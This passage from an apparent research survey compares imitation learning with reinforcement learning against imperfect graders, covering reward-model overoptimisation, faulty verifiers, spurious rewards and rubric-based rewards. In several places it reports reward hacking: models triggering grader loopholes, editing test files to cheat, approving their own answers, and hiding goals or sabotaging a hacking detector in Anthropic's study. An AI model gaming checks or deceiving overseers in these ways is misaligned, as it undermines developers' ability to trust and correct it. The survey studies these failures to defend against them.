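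Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. More preference data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

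Random noise alone could not have caused the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. A decline requires errors that get worse in the region the policy moves into.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO.

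Both studies used a model in place of people, whereas *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used real program execution. In a small GRPO experiment, the score from a fixed reward model rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on real results for 10% of the outputs, the final policy earned six times as much reward from running the programs as the policy trained against the fixed model. Their planned method for detecting drift in the reward model failed its first test.

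### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Verifiers that only accept or reject can fail in the same way. Egashira and colleagues added faults to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two small models against it. With the perfect checker, rewards rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Random errors delayed learning, and so did most systematic false rejections. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

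Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. One faulty checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the first and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% for clean training. Adding "Certainly" does little harm in itself, because the model can still do the calculation as usual. But once every answer passes, the model can learn nothing more from the reward. With "python", the models replaced the arithmetic with code they could not run and made up its output.

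The damage therefore depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and whether the accompanying behaviour makes correct answers more or less likely. Rare triggers associated with wrong answers usually disappeared, because correct answers without them earned more reward.

A checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the results. One checker accepted any answer within a set distance above or below the correct one, and performance levelled off too low. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

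Graders in ordinary use have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase. In another experiment with a judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the judge to reject the phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that it still accepted up to 31% of the time.

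A model does not always learn to exploit a grader's false acceptances. Incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 updates, apparently because they shared no feature that the model could easily learn to produce.

### Checking a few answers with a better verifier

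If a reliable check is too expensive to run on every answer, a developer can run it on some of them. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the cheap reward came from a model that estimated correctness, and the other half was a bonus for giving the suggested answer. A program could check the true result, and the experiment varied how it was used:

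| Reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy | Answers matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | None | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Cheap reward, KL penalty ten times larger | None | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| True result replaces the cheap reward where checked | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| True result replaces the cheap reward where checked | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Cheap reward with a weighted correction | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
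| True result only | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

The weighted correction makes up for the answers that nobody checks. When the program checks an answer, the reward becomes

cheap reward + (true result − cheap reward) / share of answers checked.

Suppose the faulty grader gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.75 and the program checks 5% of answers. In 95% of cases the model receives 0.75, and in the other 5% it receives 0.75 − 0.75/0.05 = −14.25. These average to zero, the correct reward. If the true result replaced the grader's reward in the checked cases, the average would be 0.71, and the model would still be rewarded for copying the suggestion.

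Egashira and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they alternated between their faulty checker and the perfect one without any correction. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten rescued runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. Wang's figures suggest that the weighting was a limiting factor as well as the number of checks, although the tasks and faults were different.

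The conditions in Wang's experiment also favoured checking. The verifier was perfect, there was a single known exploit, and the model that estimated correctness had been fitted to 4,096 further checked answers. A model trained on only the checked 5%, suitably weighted, did just as well in the end (97.5%) but learned more slowly. Large, infrequent corrections make training noisier, which could matter more on harder tasks.

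### Rewards unrelated to correctness

A reward decided by the toss of a coin corresponds to f = g = 0.5. Every model then has the same expected reward, so training should teach it nothing about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless found large improvements. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO and five different rewards:

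| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Other model families usually gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. OLMo2 models, for example, improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

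Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, before this training, to reason by writing Python code, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training on the uninformative rewards raised that share to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by more than 21 points.

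One proposed explanation for how a random reward can strengthen a habit is GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits each change to 20% of a token's current probability, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16 in one batch, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so behaviour that is already common can become more common. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably produce the improvement.

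Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, it reproduced none. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

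Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal and mainly makes the model's answers less varied. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and Qwen's memorisation of test questions could not explain those gains. Their experiments still rely mainly on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation by tracing memorisation to particular layers of the network, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating questions as leaked if the model got them right only after training.

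The mechanism remains unsettled, but a higher score after RLVR does not show that the verifier's information caused the improvement. To show that, a study needs to compare the correct reward with a random one, use more than one family of models, and test on problems written after the models were trained. On AIME 2025, which meets the last condition, the correct reward clearly outperformed all the others. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

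Several of the controlled comparisons of SFT and RL also rely on Qwen2.5-Math. Limozin and colleagues found that adding RL after SFT improved a Llama model even more than the Qwen model, so their result is more reliable than most.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit a grader may also change in ways unrelated to the graded task. Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to pass coding tests without doing the work, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where such exploits were possible.

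The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on evaluations of unrelated behaviour that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who described harmful aims. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

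Three measures helped:

- Preventing the exploits in the first place also prevented the wider effects.
- Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations worked better.
- In "inoculation prompting", the instructions during training describe exploiting the grader as acceptable. The model still exploited the tests in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

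The third result suggests that the wider change depended on whether the model learned the exploits as permitted or forbidden behaviour, not just on the exploits themselves. The study does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and selected vulnerable tasks.

Other defences target the exploits directly. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that made the graders for software agents harder to manipulate, which reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate. Another method finds an internal pattern that accompanies hacking and reduces the advantage of answers that show it strongly. This cut one model's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the model still solved only 12% of the programming problems.

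### Faults that imitation copies

Imitation does not reward a model for deceiving a grader, but it passes on whatever faults the references contain. Gupta and Joshi trained six models to imitate solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 updates, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen these solutions also learned to hack, but their real performance levelled off. Imitation had apparently made the models use the exploit often enough for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it. Removing the solutions that had failed the real task prevented this.

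Imitation can also teach an expert's style without the skill. In the best-known demonstration, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They learned to sound confident and well organised, though their factual accuracy hardly improved.

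Later results show that this conclusion holds only for a certain kind of data. Models that imitated written reasoning, such as DeepSeek's distilled models and those of Lin and colleagues, improved greatly on automatically checked answers, where style doesn't affect the score. Imitation transfers skill much better when the references show how the expert reached the answer and the student already has the knowledge those steps require. The 2023 result is still a warning that evaluators, whether people or models, may not notice what the student has failed to learn if they judge by impression.

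### Whether imitation is safer

Some researchers prefer imitation for safety, even where reinforcement learning would produce a more capable model. They argue that a model that acts as a person would is unlikely to do something no person would do. If one demonstration in a thousand contains a harmful shortcut, a model that imitates faithfully will take it about once in a thousand attempts. Under reinforcement learning, if the grader rewards the shortcut, the model can learn to take it in nearly every attempt.

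Suppose an imitator produces a harmful output once in a million attempts. If a grader picks the highest-scoring of 100 samples, it will pick a harmful output at most one time in 10,000, however badly it is designed, because it can only pick from what the imitator has written. Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) generalises this idea to an agent that chooses at random from the best few per cent of what a person might do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update changes the policy that writes the next samples.

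Critics of the argument can point out that people deceive, cut corners and make mistakes, and that a faithful imitator will do the same. A real imitator's errors can also compound, and nothing keeps its behaviour close to a person's in situations that no demonstration covers.

Imitating a narrow set of reference outputs can also cause the kind of spread in bad behaviour that Anthropic observed after reward hacking. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

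A KL penalty is a compromise that keeps reinforcement learning close to an imitator, but it offers much weaker protection than the bound. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it acted like early stopping, and in Wang's experiment a penalty ten times larger slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so a small, harmful change can be penalized less than a large, useful one.

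The safety argument also assumes that the references come from people. Developers increasingly take them from models that have already trained against a verifier, so a student can learn behaviour that began as an exploit of that verifier. In that case, matching the references closely is only weak evidence that the student behaves like a person.

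## Tasks without a reliable verifier

No program can reliably grade a poem, a summary or a piece of advice. For such work, developers can train a model to imitate good examples, or build a grader from human judgements, reference outputs or written criteria and train the model against it with reinforcement learning. The grader will make mistakes, so reinforcement learning is worthwhile only if it provides something that imitating the examples does not.

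### Summaries that people compared

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried both approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained some models to imitate the short summaries that the posters had written. For others, about 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which summary the contractors would prefer. They then used PPO with a KL penalty to train an imitation model against the reward model.

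OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did better than a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences beat the human-written reference summaries in 70% of comparisons, while a model that imitated the references perfectly would win half. The contractors who compared the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models learned to write the longest summaries allowed. Controlling for length reduced the 70% to 65%, so length explains less than half of the gain.

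Optimising too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, an effect Gao and colleagues later measured in detail. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. An over-optimised summary, which also contained swearing, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", although the man had given no such reasons.

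The experiment does not show that collecting preferences was the best use of the money. The reference summaries were not of the highest quality, and OpenAI did not test a model that imitated better summaries bought with a similar budget. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation tests also lack this comparison.

When the best of several sampled summaries was chosen using either the reward model or ROUGE, which measures word overlap, people preferred the reward model's choices. Newer methods try to get a more useful reward from references than word overlap provides.

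### Scoring key points and format

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score only selected parts of a reference answer. They call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR).

1. Before training, a language model lists the key points an answer must cover and picks short keywords for each one from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference.
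2. The same language model writes small programs that check features of the reference's style, such as its length and formatting.
3. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer. For each key point, it takes the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more.
4. The average over the key points is the content score. The reward is the average of this and the style score.

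Suppose the reference explains opportunity cost using the keywords "scarce", "choice" and "next-best option", in that order. An answer that swaps the first two scores 2/3, because only two of its three keywords follow the reference's order. An answer that goes through all three keywords twice scores 3/6, because it contains six keywords. When the score only counted how many keywords appeared, the model learned to pad its answers. It averaged 17.8 on five tests of open-ended answers, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

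The other results on these tests, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were:

| Training | Examples | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL from a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR clearly beat SFT on the same number of examples. It led SFT with ten times as many examples by only 0.6 and 1.3 points for the two models, and the larger SFT run was ahead for both on FollowBench, one of the five tests. But that run lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while RLVRR raised it to 67.9. The comparison matches the number of examples rather than the amount of computation, and RLVRR has to sample several answers to each question.

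An answer can contain the right keywords in the right order and still make false claims about them. A good explanation that takes a different approach from the references may score badly, although having three references per question reduces this risk. The style programs do not measure tone, which Jiang and colleagues expect the keywords to capture indirectly.

### A critic that looks for the expert

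In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic alongside the policy. Their method, RARO, shows the critic two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the policy. The critic reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. Both earn a partial reward for a tie.

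If a tie earns the critic 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. When two answers are equally good, a critic without the tie option would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. Removing it lowered a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 41.3% to 38.6%. The critic also needs to keep training on answers from earlier stages. Without them, accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT.

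Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, on a collection of mathematics problems called DeepMath, and on poetry. On the first two tasks, they could also compare it with RLVR:

| Task | Parameters | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
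| Poetry, wins against expert poems | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | no verifier |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO scored about 3 points below RLVR on Countdown but almost 10 points below it on DeepMath. The gap is probably larger on DeepMath because checking a Countdown answer takes only simple arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem. A learned critic may therefore be least reliable on the tasks where developers most need a substitute for a verifier.

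The SFT models in the table imitated expert answers that contained no reasoning, the form of imitation that did worst in the card game. Cai and colleagues also had the base model write reasoning for each expert answer and then trained on the result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.6% on DeepMath, still below RARO. They did not compare RARO with SFT on an expert's own reasoning, which most collections of expert answers lack.

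The critic's task is to recognise the expert's answer, so an answer that is obviously better than the expert's can receive no reward. The policy also receives no penalty for a mistake that the critic overlooks. The poetry test has a similar weakness. GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and how well they followed the prompt, so the 25% reflects one model's preferences.

### Combining a verifier with human examples

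Tests can show that a bug fix works, but not that the programmer will still recognise the code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a critic to cover what the verifier leaves out. The critic estimates the probability that a person wrote the output, and the reward in their method, VARL, is

reward = verifier's score (0 or 1) × critic's probability.

A fix that fails its tests earns nothing, however human it looks. A fix that passes earns more if it resembles human work.

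The critic also discourages the policy from repeating one successful formula. If a feature appears in some share of human outputs and some share of the policy's, an ideal critic that sees the feature gives a probability of

human share / (human share + policy's share).

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone. If 50% of the policy's stories do, each ominous story gets a probability of only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, of being human-written. If only 5% do, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or about 0.67. In both cases, training pushes the policy back towards the human rate.

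Damani and colleagues compared the method with SFT and RLVR on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as human ones. RLVR was also accurate but often rewrote the whole program, although the prompt told it not to. SFT made small edits but struggled to improve accuracy.
- **Stories.** A language model's preference took the place of the verifier. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model. RLVR won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories were ominous. SFT lowered the win rate, because its stories lost coherence and fell into repetition.
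- **Countdown with a flawed grader.** The model could earn the reward by editing the test file. VARL raised the share of puzzles it really solved from 20% to 60% and cheated about 1% of the time. RLVR after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time with every KL penalty tested, even though only 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

The third result depends on most of the demonstrations being honest, and Damani and colleagues do not expect the method to prevent reward hacking in every case. The critic can also learn the wrong differences. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. The researchers solved this by giving the critic short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. However, the policy is then not rewarded for matching anything the descriptions leave out.

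### Rubrics written for each question

Another way to use a reference is to turn it into a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled by importance. A second language model, the judge, then checked an answer against the criteria. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

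Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one still scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. In the version that worked best overall, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, without fixed weights.

They trained a model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others:

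| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge sees only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubrics written without a reference | 32.0% |
| RL, doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, rubrics written from a reference | 35.9% |

Reference answers were much more useful here as a basis for grading than as text to copy. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on them.

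*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports a similar contrast without using expert answers. A model combined its own attempts into a reference answer and wrote a rubric from it. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics beat SFT on the same reference answers for all three models tested. A Llama model scored 0.38 with reinforcement learning and 0.28 with SFT.

### A test with known answers

It is hard to tell how much a grader's errors matter when no correct grades exist. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying a task that a program can check, but not using the program during training. The prompts contained requirements such as a maximum length or a forbidden word. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, another judged whether the answer satisfied each item, and the reward was based on the share of items judged satisfied. The rule-based program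 then scored the trained model, which had 7 billion parameters, on IFEval, the instruction-following test that DeepSeek also used.

| Training | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 | 87.6 |
| SFT on a 120-billion-parameter model's outputs | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| RL, checklist, 20-billion-parameter verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| RL, checklist, 120-billion-parameter verifier | 85.0 | 90.2 |
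| RL, rule-based program | 88.9 | 87.8 |

Training with a 20-billion-parameter verifier therefore gave a better result than imitating a model six times the verifier's size. The lead on IFEval is small for a test of 541 prompts, but SFT also made the model worse at mathematics.

The checklist was essential to this result. When the same 20-billion-parameter verifier gave one overall verdict on each answer, the trained model scored 80.8, slightly below SFT. The verifier recognised only 48% of fully correct answers when it judged them as a whole, but 87% of the requirements that an answer had met when it judged item by item. Averaging also reduces random error. The standard deviation of one yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 0.5, but for the average of eight independent verdicts it is at most 0.18. Averaging does not help if the verifier makes the same mistake on every item. With the 120-billion-parameter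 verifier, a single verdict did about as well as the checklist.

Checklist quality also mattered. After 200 updates with the smaller verifier, the model scored 82.4 with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and 75.1 with checklists it wrote itself.

Dash and colleagues also let the model grade its own answers. Without safeguards, it learned to approve almost all of them, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1. Labelled grading examples and a penalty for unjustified approval prevented this, but the best score with these safeguards was only 77.0.

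These results are evidence about learning from an imperfect grader, not about writing or advice. Whether a text avoids a certain word has a definite answer, but Dash and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether advice is wise may not break down into separate yes-or-no questions.

### What rubrics leave out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

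To measure the judge's errors, they had a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the share of these decisions that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the specific claim.

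The weaker judge's score kept rising throughout training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 updates of that score's peak.

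Training with a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Models that graded with the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that check for the presence of something, and no criterion had a negative weight. A longer answer with more claims can satisfy more of these criteria, but it also has more chances for error. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

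### Where plain imitation remains sensible

Imitation works best when the examples directly show what the developer wants. Human bug fixes show how small an edit should be but not how to find the next bug, which may be why SFT taught the model to keep edits small but not to find bugs. Examples also directly show format and house style. In the RLVRR experiment, SFT on 10,000 answers gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 80% of RLVRR's improvement, without anyone designing a reward. However, as the repetitive stories show, a model can copy the style of each sentence and still repeat itself over a long text.

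Feedback may also be too scarce to train a useful grader, as Gao and colleagues found with small sets of comparisons. Even with enough comparisons, reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI needed about 320 GPU-days for its 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. A developer with a few hundred good answers and nobody to compare new ones can start SFT immediately. RARO also needs only demonstrations, but it has to train a critic and sample many answers.

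Some tasks are too expensive or dangerous to learn by trial and error. This is rarely a problem when the score comes from a model grading text, but it is when the score depends on what happens to a patient or a car. A model can instead learn from recordings of experts. It may still encounter situations the recordings don't cover, so it may also need an expert's corrections, as in DAgger.

Finally, a developer may trust the demonstrator and want to match it rather than surpass it. For example, a company that wants contracts in its approved wording gains nothing from a policy that discovers new wording a grader prefers. If the demonstrator is a model whose token probabilities are available, the developer can also use on-policy distillation, which needs no verifier.
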